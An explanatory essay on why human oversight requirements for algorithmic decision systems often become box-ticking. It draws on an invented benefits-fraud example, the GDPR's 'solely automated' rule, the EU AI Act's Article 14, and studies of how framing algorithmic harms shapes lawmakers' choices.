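# How oversight requirements for automated systems become box-ticking

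## What is an oversight requirement, and when is it only box-ticking?

An oversight requirement is a rule that people must monitor, review or be able to stop an automated system. Governments and companies use such systems to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan or a job interview. The outputs are sometimes wrong or biased against particular groups, and the damage that a person or group suffers from them, or from the way an organisation uses them, is called algorithmic harm. Lawmakers often respond by requiring a human check. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, limits which important decisions organisations may leave entirely to software. Washington State lets public agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green,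 2021) collects 41 policy documents with such provisions from around the world.

Agencies want the consistency of software and someone who can respond to an individual's circumstances, and a human check seems to offer both. It does so only if the person can catch and correct the system's mistakes, and Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence for that. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is a typical example of how these requirements are worded, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints it in full. It covers high-risk systems, meaning those whose product type or intended purpose brings the strictest set of duties. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias,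 the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it omits, despite evidence against it. Oversight is box-ticking when an organisation carries out and records every step of a duty like this but corrects almost nothing.

### From output to decision

Some automated systems make decisions without human review. For example, a program might compare a claimant's declared income with a tax record, find a mismatch and cut the payment. Such a program doesn't need AI; a few fixed rules are enough. Other systems produce a score, a ranking or a recommendation and leave the final decision to a person.

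The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions, points out in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that software has already selected which data count and drawn inferences from them before a recommendation reaches the screen. If a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it. One of the briefing's examples is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they often followed the tool. This doesn't prove that they deferred to it, since they may have agreed for reasons of their own.

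In an invented example, a benefits agency screens 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its software flags 95 of the fraudulent claims and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest claims | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

So about 84% of the agency's 590 flags are for honest people's claims, even though the software isn't unusually faulty. Fraud is rare, so a small error rate across thousands of honest claims produces more false flags than a high detection rate across a hundred frauds produces correct ones.

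The agency requires a caseworker to review every flag before it stops a payment. She can confirm the flag or override it, which means departing from the system's output. If she judged every flag correctly, she would confirm 95 and override 495. If she confirmed them all, 495 honest people would lose their money. Even a perfect reviewer would not catch the five frauds that the software missed, because the rule sends her only the flagged cases.

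### Where a person can stand

In a review step, a person, the reviewer, examines an output either before or after it takes effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts these cases by what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

A reviewer is a "gate" if nothing can take effect without her. The caseworker in the example is a gate because no payment stops until she confirms the flag. A reviewer is a "switch" if the process runs by itself and she can only intervene. For example, the agency might let the software stop payments overnight while a supervisor watches a dashboard and reverses any stop that looks wrong. The older labels are "human in the loop" for the gate and "human on the loop" for the switch. The two jobs can involve nearly the same screen, but if the reviewer stops responding, a gate holds up the queue while a switch lets every error through.

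Baum and Laux use the term "human oversight" only for the switch. They consider someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgment, to be part of the process rather than its overseer. Lawyers often use the term for both positions. Under either usage, a well-prepared supervisor with a working veto may protect claimants better than a compulsory signature does.

A reviewer can also come in after the agency has stopped a payment and the claimant has complained. The UK data protection regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), includes human intervention and the chance to contest a decision among the safeguards for fully automated decisions. This reviewer may have an advantage over the caseworker, because the claimant can supply evidence that the file lacked. But she sees only the cases of people who complain. *Just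 AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that some people never file because they don't know the procedure or fear that complaining will count against them. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of sound decisions. If one in ten of the 495 honest claimants complained and every one of them won, about 445 would still be without their money.

Periodic checks of logs or samples usually come too late to change the decisions they examine and can improve only later ones. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, assign this work to a separate "systemic" layer of oversight, whose staff monitor the overall results and can have the system recalibrated or retrained. The benefits agency could use such a layer. Its caseworker reviews flags one at a time, so no single case shows her that roughly five in six flags concern honest people, and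 she can't change the threshold for flagging.

### Corrective power

The important property of a safeguard at any of these positions is its corrective power, which is its ability to improve outcomes when the system is wrong. A reviewer's corrective power depends on four conditions.

- She can notice that an output is wrong.
- She knows, or can find out, what the right outcome is.
- She has the authority to change it.
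- She has the time to do so, and a reason to.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) arrived at nearly the same set of conditions by asking when a person can reliably avert a risk. She must be able to take some action that would avert it (causal power), know enough about the risk and the remedy (epistemic access), control her own attention and conduct (self-control), and want to avert the risk (fitting intentions). The list above splits knowledge in two because a reviewer can sense that something is off and still not know what the answer should be. It joins self-control and intentions under time and reason, which an employer can most directly give or withhold.

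Whether a caseworker notices a problem depends first on what she can see. If her screen shows only a name, a risk score and the word "flagged", an honest claimant and a fraudulent one look alike. Gaube and colleagues divide noticing into whether the relevant information is available, whether the reviewer detects it and whether she interprets it correctly. Experiments on automation bias mostly concern the last two. Suppose the caseworker does notice that the software has treated one month of overtime as if the claimant earned it all year. The flag is now suspect, but she can't tell whether the claimant qualifies without seeing payslips.

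People who oversee an automated system may have authority on paper that they can't use in practice. A stop button that doesn't work is a clear example of what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a choice that only seems to make a difference. Organisational pressure can have the same effect. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

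Reviewing 590 flags at two minutes each takes just under 20 hours. A phone call and a look at some payslips could easily take half an hour per flag, which would bring the total to 295 hours. Reviewers who have enough time also need a reason to spend it on checking. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 matched tax data against the income welfare recipients had reported, staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices. But the EDPS describes performance targets that favoured the volume of notices over their accuracy, and many employees who processed notices without proper review.

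A serious shortfall in any one condition can make oversight ineffective, even when the others are met. A caseworker with the expertise, payslips and time to check flags still corrects nothing if her manager reinstates every flag she clears. All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough, since it depends on the setting and the stakes.

### Why the signature looks the same

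Suppose the agency's database stores the caseworker's name, the time and the outcome of each review. Two caseworkers confirm a flag on the same afternoon. One has read the file, phoned the employer and concluded that the claimant hid income. The other has only clicked the button that the software had already highlighted. Their entries have the same form because all three fields describe the click. The four conditions concern what happened before the click and what could have happened after it. Logging how long the file stayed open would help a little, but the log would also show a long review if a caseworker left the file open during lunch.

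Real approval logs have this limit too. *Who Approved This?* (2026) is a case study of a financial technology startup where AI coding agents act through human accounts. The startup's logs showed which account approved which version of the code, and when, but gave only weak evidence of how closely anyone had looked at it. Researchers have coined several terms for this gap between recorded approval and actual review. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot, in practice, exercise independent judgment. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on large language models, distinguishes "ceremonial" from substantive review and warns that review tends to become ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads fluently.

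Checklists can have the same problem. Langer and colleagues sketch some items that an auditor might draw from Article 14, such as whether a stop button exists and whether the reviewer has had adequate training. The benefits agency could pass on both even if its caseworker still clicks whatever the software highlights.

Counting overrides is a better measure. The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers override. In the benefits agency, a rate near zero would show that review was failing, because most of the flags are wrong. A high rate is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show whether the reviewer overrode the right flags. The ideal caseworker would override the 495 wrong flags out of 590, a rate of 84%. A caseworker who cleared 495 flags at random would have the same rate, but on average she would let through about 80 of the 95 frauds and leave about 80 honest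 people without payment. A third who cleared all 590 would correct every wrongful flag but also pay every fraudster the software caught, so any count of errors corrected needs a count of correct outputs undone beside it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* accordingly calls for qualitative case reviews alongside the rates. A more direct test is to plant known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) includes this among its proposed indicators for human review of AI-built software.

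### Meaningful and effective oversight

Laws usually refer to review that is more than a token gesture as "meaningful human involvement". The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, for example, treats a decision as solely automated if there is no such involvement, though the exact test differs between laws. The EDPS, which says it is not offering a legal interpretation, distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight. Oversight is meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions and she has the power and position to monitor the system in substance rather than as a formality. Oversight is effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, above all by preventing or mitigating harm and promoting fairness.

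These definitions overlap, since both mention better decisions, and Sterz and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms. The words are still worth distinguishing, because "meaningful" mostly describes the reviewer's part in the decision, while "effective" describes what happens to the people it affects. If the caseworker has payslips, real authority and enough time, her involvement looks meaningful by most standards. But if well-written letters sway her, she could clear articulate fraudsters and confirm the flags of honest people who write badly. Her review may then do no good, and an inspector who looked only at her training, powers and workload would not find out, because he would need to know which claims were honest.

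Calling a review box-ticking is likewise a claim about its effect, not its motive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly defines "compliance theater" as a control that looks as the policy says it should but in operation does not mitigate the named risk. A conscientious caseworker who has no access to payslips may be ticking boxes, while an agency that set up its review purely to satisfy the lawyers may still get real corrections from a stubborn caseworker. Review can also serve purposes other than correction. A named official who must answer for a decision has some value even if she never changes one, and Sterz and colleagues list accountability among the other aims that oversight could serve. But a safeguard that policymakers adopted against wrong outputs has to be judged on wrong outputs, for a particular system, reviewer and kind of error. An override rate of 2% would be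 strong evidence against the benefits agency's review, but it may be exactly right for a system that gets one flag in fifty wrong.

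## How are algorithmic harms presented to policymakers, and does the presentation matter?

The head of the benefits agency could tell a parliamentary committee that its fraud software catches 95% of fraudulent claims, or that five in six of the people it flags are honest. Both statements are true, because the first figure is a share of all fraudulent claims and the second is a share of the people flagged.

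A committee that hears only the first figure will probably ask about the missing 5%, or how much money the agency saves. It would then think of technical remedies, such as better data or a lower threshold for flagging, which would catch a few more frauds but also flag more honest people. A committee that hears the second figure is likelier to ask what happens to flagged claimants before anyone checks, and how long they go without money. Having a caseworker look at each flag is an obvious answer, but so are raising the threshold, using the software only to decide whom to phone, and not using it at all.

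The same flags can be described in other ways that are also true. One honest claimant in twenty gets flagged. A flagged claim is sixteen times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim picked at random (16% against 1%), which makes the flags sound like good leads for an investigator. Choosing among such descriptions is called framing. It stresses one aspect of a problem and so influences which remedy looks natural. Framing is part of risk communication, the way experts, officials and advocates describe a danger, its likelihood and its uncertainty to those who must decide about it.

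### An experiment with 7,300 legislative offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, report a field experiment testing whether framing affects what lawmakers do. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI for state legislators.

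The six messages combined three kinds of content with two frames, one stressing economic and technological competition and the other stressing ethical and social effects. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered neutral expert information with fact sheets. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website.

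Schiff and Schiff then counted link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and narratives raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical frame worked as well as the economic one, and they add in an article for a London School of Economics blog that this held in both parties. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did offices in states with less experience of AI legislation.

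These percentages are relative. If ten in every hundred control offices had responded, a 34% increase would mean thirteen or fourteen.

Because the emails were randomly assigned to offices, the differences in engagement can be attributed to the emails. But a click shows only attention, which may not affect a vote. A staff member may have clicked out of curiosity, and a legislator may attend a webinar on facial recognition and come away unconvinced. The blog article calls narratives "at least as persuasive" as expert information, which is a stronger claim than the measurements support, since clicks and attendance don't show what anyone believed afterwards. The result on frames has the same limit, since a legislator who read about Robert Williams and another who read about China might both click but write very different bills.

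Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, used a design closer to lawmaking, testing whether research on pending bills changed state legislators' positions. He met about 75 legislators in an unnamed Southern state and briefed each of them on four bills drawn at random from sixteen, a procedure he describes in the Niskanen Center's *policymakers follow informed expertise*. Zelizer varied which bills a legislator heard about. The same method could test framing if it varied how a briefing described a problem.

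### Whose framing does Congress pick up?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for evidence that the way the public talks about AI affects Congress. He collected about 4.9 million tweets about AI by members of the public from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 by members of Congress. He then used text analysis to identify three frames: innovation (growth and productivity), competition (mainly with China) and ethics (such as bias, rights and safety).

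The ethics frame appeared in 28% of the congressional tweets, about as often as the innovation frame, and in only 5% of the public's, so members of Congress had certainly come across the ethical vocabulary. Schiff mainly tested whether a rise in the public's attention to AI, or to one of the frames, predicted a later rise in Congress's attention. Public attention to AI in general did predict it, more strongly than in any other pairing of public, media and policymakers. When he tested the frames separately, the public seemed to lead Congress only in discussion of the economic side of AI.

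This is a little surprising, since one might expect people subject to automated decisions to have special influence on ethical questions. Legislators may pay more attention to voters who talk about jobs and growth. Or they may get their ethical concerns from sources such as academics or advocacy groups, and so not need to wait for the public. Schiff is cautious about causation, because a similar pattern in two series of tweets may reflect congruence rather than influence. The result is also consistent with the email experiment, which covered state legislators and messages addressed to them directly.

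### From bias to transparency in Idaho

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how the description of a problem and its remedy change together. It combines a survey of state legislators with case studies of four AI measures that became law between 2019 and 2022.

The survey went to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. Those who answered may well care more about AI than the rest, so the percentages are rough. Given two options, 73% called the social and ethical risks of AI a major concern rather than saying they would not be too difficult to address. The parties hardly differed on this, but they differed a great deal on particular uses. For example, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits. Privacy legislation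 had the support of 64% of respondents, and 45% supported requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products, again with no clear party difference.

In 2019, the Idaho legislature considered a bill on software that scores defendants to help decide whether to release them before trial. Supporters first argued that these tools allowed racial bias into these decisions. One legislator denied that the bias existed, and a representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers said it was speculative, whereas the existing bail system already treated people unfairly. The bill's sponsor, Representative Chaney, then changed his argument, saying the main problem was that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. The final bill, which passed unanimously, dropped the requirement to show that a tool was free of bias but kept public access to its documentation.

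So the stated problem changed from bias to secrecy, and the remedy from proof of fairness to disclosure. Public documents may help an outsider discover that a tool is biased, but a defendant can still face a biased tool that is fully documented, and the final bill didn't require anyone to show that a tool was unbiased.

At least two things besides the new framing could explain the new remedy. Legislators doubted that anyone could validate a tool as free of bias, and that objection would have weakened the original bill however its supporters described the problem. The bill also had a powerful backer in Jeff Clayton, who led a trade association of bail insurers and was central to drafting and amending it. The association's members lose business when courts release people without bail. Clayton told the committee that transparency was worth having whether or not anyone solved racial bias. The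 bill's backers may have wanted it for other reasons and used the framing to win votes.

In 2019 Illinois required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Both parties supported the bill. Two years later an amendment returned the focus to racial bias. It required companies to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants and hires if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. The amendment passed, but a small group of Republicans voted against it. A safeguard can win broad support because it requires little. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notification alone might fail to stop discrimination while giving employers cover to use the software.

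Legislators don't always choose mild remedies. Colorado's 2022 law on facial recognition paused new purchases by police and public schools, and some Republicans voted for it. Six academics testified for the law, which may have mattered more than how the harms were framed. Jacobson and colleagues studied only measures that passed, so their cases can't show which descriptions make a bill fail.

None of these studies shows that a framing leads lawmakers to choose human review. Schiff and Schiff didn't ask the offices to choose a remedy, Schiff measured tweets, and the disputes that Jacobson and colleagues follow are mostly about disclosure, notice, reporting and purchasing. Telling a committee that "five in six flagged people are honest" could plausibly make it more likely to choose review by a caseworker, but this is inferred from the wording. A direct test would randomly assign officials one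 of the two descriptions and ask them to choose between a higher threshold, a review step, compensation and not using the software.

### What calling a harm a risk brings with it

When an honest claimant's payment stops, a particular person has been harmed and can ask for her money back. An official who calls the same thing a risk is usually talking about all the claimants and about the future. In the simplest formula, a risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. If a wrongful stop costs a claimant £400 and happens to one honest claimant in twenty, the expected loss is £20 per honest claimant, or £198,000 for all 9,900 of them. The agency can compare that with the fraud it prevents and conclude that the software is worth having. It can do this without repaying anyone, and the calculation leaves out harms that are hard to price, such as the fear of eviction.

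Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that this change of vocabulary has legal consequences. Lawmakers who treat AI harms as risks tend to import tools from fields such as environmental and product safety law, asking organisations to assess the risk, reduce it and document what they did. These tools bring "policy baggage", her term for the conventions and weaknesses they carry over from their old fields.

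One of these habits is to assume that the technology will be used and that the task is to fix it. Kaminski calls this "techno-correctionist", a term she borrows from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. One of Kaminski's examples is a widely used American algorithm for choosing which patients should get extra care. In 2019 researchers found that it used past health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the software underestimated their needs and cut the number of Black patients it identified by more than half. The researchers called for a better measure rather than an end to the algorithm. That may well have been best for future patients, but it did nothing for those who had already missed out on care, and the question of whether to use such software at all hardly came up.

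A risk assessment can also make a political choice look technical. For example, an agency that uses software to detect fraud has to decide how many honest people it may flag for each fraud it catches. A statistician can work out the effects of each threshold, but she can't derive the acceptable number from the data. If the agency leaves the choice to her, the legislature never votes on it. Risk regulation also tends to leave out redress. Kaminski found that most of the laws and proposals she examined gave people no right to contest an AI decision, and that risk regulation in general often has no means of compensating people. The laws and proposals didn't shield companies from lawsuits, but she thinks existing American tort law would miss many of these harms.

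Kaminski's comparison of the GDPR, the draft EU AI Act, two American bills and a voluntary risk management framework from a US standards agency shows that the vocabulary of risk and a particular set of regulatory tools often appear together. It can't show that the same lawmakers would have written different rules if they had spoken of harms. Some of her material also suggests that the word "risk" alone doesn't determine much about how strict the rules are. American risk regulation keeps new medicines and nuclear reactors out of use until someone has shown that they are safe enough, and the draft EU AI Act banned some uses outright. Perhaps AI lawmakers have mostly borrowed the lighter kind of risk regulation, and the vocabulary makes this easy to overlook.

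Kaminski also sets out a strong case for risk rules, one she has made herself in earlier work. Regulators can apply them before anyone is hurt. A lawsuit needs someone who knows she has been harmed, can trace the harm to the software and can afford to prove it. Someone who has lost £400 is unlikely to hire an expert witness. Even if she did and won, the agency might pay her and leave its threshold unchanged. A regulator who examined the system in advance could have the threshold changed for all 9,900 honest claimants, including those who would never complain.

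This reply seems right about prevention, but it doesn't address the complaint about redress, because some errors will get past any assessment. Lawmakers can pursue both. Kaminski suggests adding liability, design mandates and conditional licensing, where a regulator permits a system only for certain uses. For example, a licence might let the benefits agency use flags to decide whom to phone but not to stop a payment.

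Even a ban can lead to human review if it covers only decisions made without a person. One of the American bills, from Washington State, would have barred public agencies from using an "automated final decision system" for decisions that affect people's legal rights. Kaminski reads this as a ban on serious government decisions made with AI and no human in the loop. On that reading, the benefits agency could keep its software and comply by having a caseworker make the final decision. That solves the problem if it is defined as the lack of a human decision-maker, but it might not stop honest people from losing their payments.

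### How official reports describe uncertainty

The benefits example has so far assumed a known fraud rate, but real agencies often have only an estimate. If 5% of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent instead of 1%, the same software would flag 475 frauds and 475 honest claims, and the share of flagged claims that are honest would fall from five in six to one in two. An adviser who knows only that the fraud rate is between 1% and 5% should give the committee that range and explain what it depends on. A single alarming or reassuring figure would mislead the committee by hiding the uncertainty, even if the figure later turned out to be correct.

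Governments have commissioned expert reports partly to get this kind of advice about AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on general-purpose AI, systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

The summary distinguishes between dangers by the strength of the evidence for them. Bengio and colleagues write that criminals' use of AI-generated content for scams and blackmail is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. On manipulation, they specify that the evidence of AI-generated content matching human writing comes from experiments. On biological weapons, they report that several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests "could not rule out" meaningful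 help to novices, which is different from showing that the models did help. They consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically, and they name possible causes for a slowdown and for an acceleration. A minister can use these distinctions. If she knows that a harm occurs but not how often, she can pay for better records. If the evidence comes only from experiments, she may want to see what happens outside them.

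Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Human oversight requirements are a likely example of the first mistake, since Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that reviewers could do what the rules required. The dilemma doesn't settle how long to wait, and their report makes no policy recommendations, so governments and readers must judge for themselves whether a particular safeguard is worth requiring.

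Even if writers describe each risk carefully, they still have to choose which risks to include. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, while the 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope because uncertainty is high at the frontier and other bodies are assessing the broader concerns. But a minister who read the 2026 edition as a survey of all AI risks would find little in it about a fraud tool that wrongly flags honest claimants.

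The forewords show that the same findings can serve different aims. Bengio writes about the pace of progress and its risks. The British minister for AI writes about building trust so that people adopt the technology and prosper, and his Indian counterpart writes about fair access to models and computing power.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence aims to give a "balanced" analysis of risks and opportunities in its *Preliminary Report* (2026), which has sections on human rights, health, education and the economy. This balance is also a frame, because officials who read about benefits and dangers side by side may be more inclined to ask how to make a system acceptable than whether to use it.

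## How does a governance document turn a risk into an oversight duty?

Suppose the committee has heard that five in six flagged claimants are honest and has decided to keep the software anyway. It still has to give the agency a duty that the agency can carry out and an inspector can look for. A rule that caseworkers must never confirm a wrong flag would be useless, because nobody could promise to obey it.

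The committee is worried about over-reliance. For example, the software flags an honest claimant, the caseworker confirms the flag because it came from the software, and the claimant loses her money. Existing laws have turned this risk into oversight duties in several ways, but each leaves out something the committee knew when it started.

### Three kinds of wording

Green's survey shows the range of wordings governments had tried by 2021. Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, and followed up academic articles and news stories about regulation. He also collected documents on two controversial kinds of American software, tools that score criminal defendants and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a county's child welfare staff decide which families to investigate. He kept the 41 documents that gave an official mandate or guidance on human oversight of public-sector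 algorithms. He then read each one for the principle it stressed most, drawing his categories from the texts instead of fixing them beforehand.

| Approach | Laws and bills | Policy guidance | Documents on the two kinds of tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Stress human discretion | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Ask for "meaningful" human input | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
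| Total | 23 | 8 | 10 | 41 |

The first approach restricts decisions that software makes alone, or gives people rights against them. Twelve of these laws let a person ask for human intervention after the decision.

Documents that stress discretion cover software that advises officials, and they state that the officials remain free to disagree. The developer of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, acknowledged that the tool makes mistakes and wrote that staff should be encouraged to override it where appropriate. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin similarly accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges could decide how much weight to give them. Allegheny County went further and claimed that its tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. That claim depends on what workers actually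 do, which a rule allowing them to disagree can't establish.

The seven documents that call for "meaningful" input recognise that a person can be present and contribute nothing. None defines the word precisely, but Green found three recurring elements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system reaches its outputs, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the system's recommendation. These elements are much closer to the conditions for corrective power, but they still describe the reviewer and how she works. An agency could meet all three without knowing how many wrong flags she catches.

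The counts don't measure how common each approach is worldwide. Green chose the ten tool documents because the tools were controversial, and all ten fall under the discretion approach. Without them, that approach would account for 4 of 31 documents. Many of the twenty "solely" laws also copy or implement the GDPR, so they don't reflect twenty independent choices of wording. The survey is better evidence of what the wordings have in common.

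### The loophole in "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, includes the right to obtain human intervention among the possible safeguards.

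The right depends on the word "solely". If the benefits agency lets its software stop payments by itself, it needs one of the exceptions, presumably a law, and the 495 honest claimants have the protections that come with that exception. If the agency instead hires a caseworker who clicks "confirm" on all 590 flags, then, read literally, Article 22 no longer applies, because a person took part. The same 495 people still lose their money, and they also lose the right to ask for a human to look at their case, although other data protection rules still cover them.

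Some official guidance has encouraged the literal reading. An undated page from the British regulator, the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, explains that for a decision to be solely automated "there must be no human involvement in the decision-making process". Yet Green quotes the same regulator as writing in 2020 that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. (Article 22 remains in force in the EU, while the UK has since replaced it with new articles, 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.)

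European data protection authorities tried to close the loophole through guidelines. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes their warning that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, gives the guidelines' example of a decision that falls outside the article. In that example, software produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and considers other factors before deciding.

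The example excludes a caseworker who only clicks. It doesn't exclude one who reads every file, considers the claimant's circumstances and confirms nearly all the wrong flags, because it covers what she considers, not whether she is right. Guidelines also can't change the word in the statute, so their effect depends on how courts and regulators apply them.

Green's simpler objection to the "solely" approach is that public agencies usually have a person make the final decision already, especially in fields such as criminal justice and child welfare. A restriction on fully automated decisions therefore misses many of the systems that cause public concern, even if no agency tries to evade it.

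### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act addresses over-reliance less directly. Suppose a company sells its fraud software to the benefits agency. If the software counts as a high-risk system, the Act gives part of the duty to the company, as the provider, and part to the agency, as the deployer.

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, that need an outside conformity check. The second covers systems whose intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, so the fraud software would probably qualify. The software must also meet the Act's definition of AI, which requires that it infer from its input how to produce its outputs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification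 of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. A program that compares two income figures by fixed rules may fall outside the Act even though it can stop the same payments.

The error rate has no role in this step, so the figure the committee started from doesn't affect which oversight duty applies. If two systems serve the same purpose, they are equally high-risk even if one is wrong in 84% of its flags and the other in 2%. That is defensible, because the provider has to classify the system before anyone knows how it will perform in use. Article 15 of the Act separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions.

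Article 6(3) then lets a provider exempt a system on the Annex III list if it meets any one of four conditions.

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of a finished human activity, for example by making a decision letter clearer.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment "without proper human review".
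- It does preparatory work, such as finding the legal provisions that a caseworker will need.

The idea behind all four is that the system doesn't materially influence the decision. A system can never use the exemption if it profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, behaviour or economic situation. The fraud software would almost certainly be excluded because it uses claimants' data to estimate how likely each of them is to be cheating.

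A different tool might compare caseworkers' finished decisions with earlier ones and point out the unusual ones. Oddly, under the condition on "proper human review", this tool may escape the high-risk rules, including the article on human oversight, if its provider intends a person to review each discrepancy properly. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission explains that "proper" review must be "meaningful and comprehensive" and must consider what went into the original assessment as well as the tool's result. The tool should therefore give information about each discrepancy, not merely flag it.

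But the provider judges for itself whether the condition holds, before the tool goes on sale. The reviewers will work for the deployer and may not have seen the tool by then. The provider has to document its assessment and register the system, and authorities can later reclassify the system and penalise the provider if it misclassified the system to get round the rules. The assessment doesn't have to include evidence that any review took place or that it worked.

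### What human involvement changes

The draft guidelines are stricter about human involvement than a rule that uses the word "solely". The Commission writes that a person's presence doesn't affect whether a system falls under Annex III, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, and a provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The work people do alongside a system may help show that its task is narrow or preparatory, but a system that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case doesn't count as preparatory, even if a person makes the final decision.

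So the agency that hires someone to click "confirm" might avoid Article 22 on a literal reading, but it would still be subject to the AI Act. This removes one incentive for token review, but it doesn't improve the review.

The Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026 and closed its consultation in July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 20 November, reports that the Commission had not yet adopted a final version. A software vendor's blog, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, says adoption is planned for the end of 2026. The final text won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines cover only classification, and the Commission plans separate ones on how to comply with the Act's requirements.

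### From over-reliance to awareness

Once a system is high-risk, Article 14 applies. Its fourth paragraph requires the provider to supply the system so that, "as appropriate and proportionate", the people overseeing it can understand it, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, reverse that output and stop the system.

The law therefore names over-reliance explicitly, which is unusual. But it addresses the danger that the caseworker will confirm wrong flags by requiring software that enables her to stay aware that people tend to do this. A supplier might offer a warning on the screen and a page in the manual as compliance. She could read both and still have no payslips to check the flag against. The paragraph also gives her the power to reverse an output, but it doesn't specify how often she should recognise one that needs reversing.

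Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This shows that lawmakers can put a number into an oversight duty, but the number here is only a count of reviewers. If both reviewers trust the software for the same reason, the second may add little.

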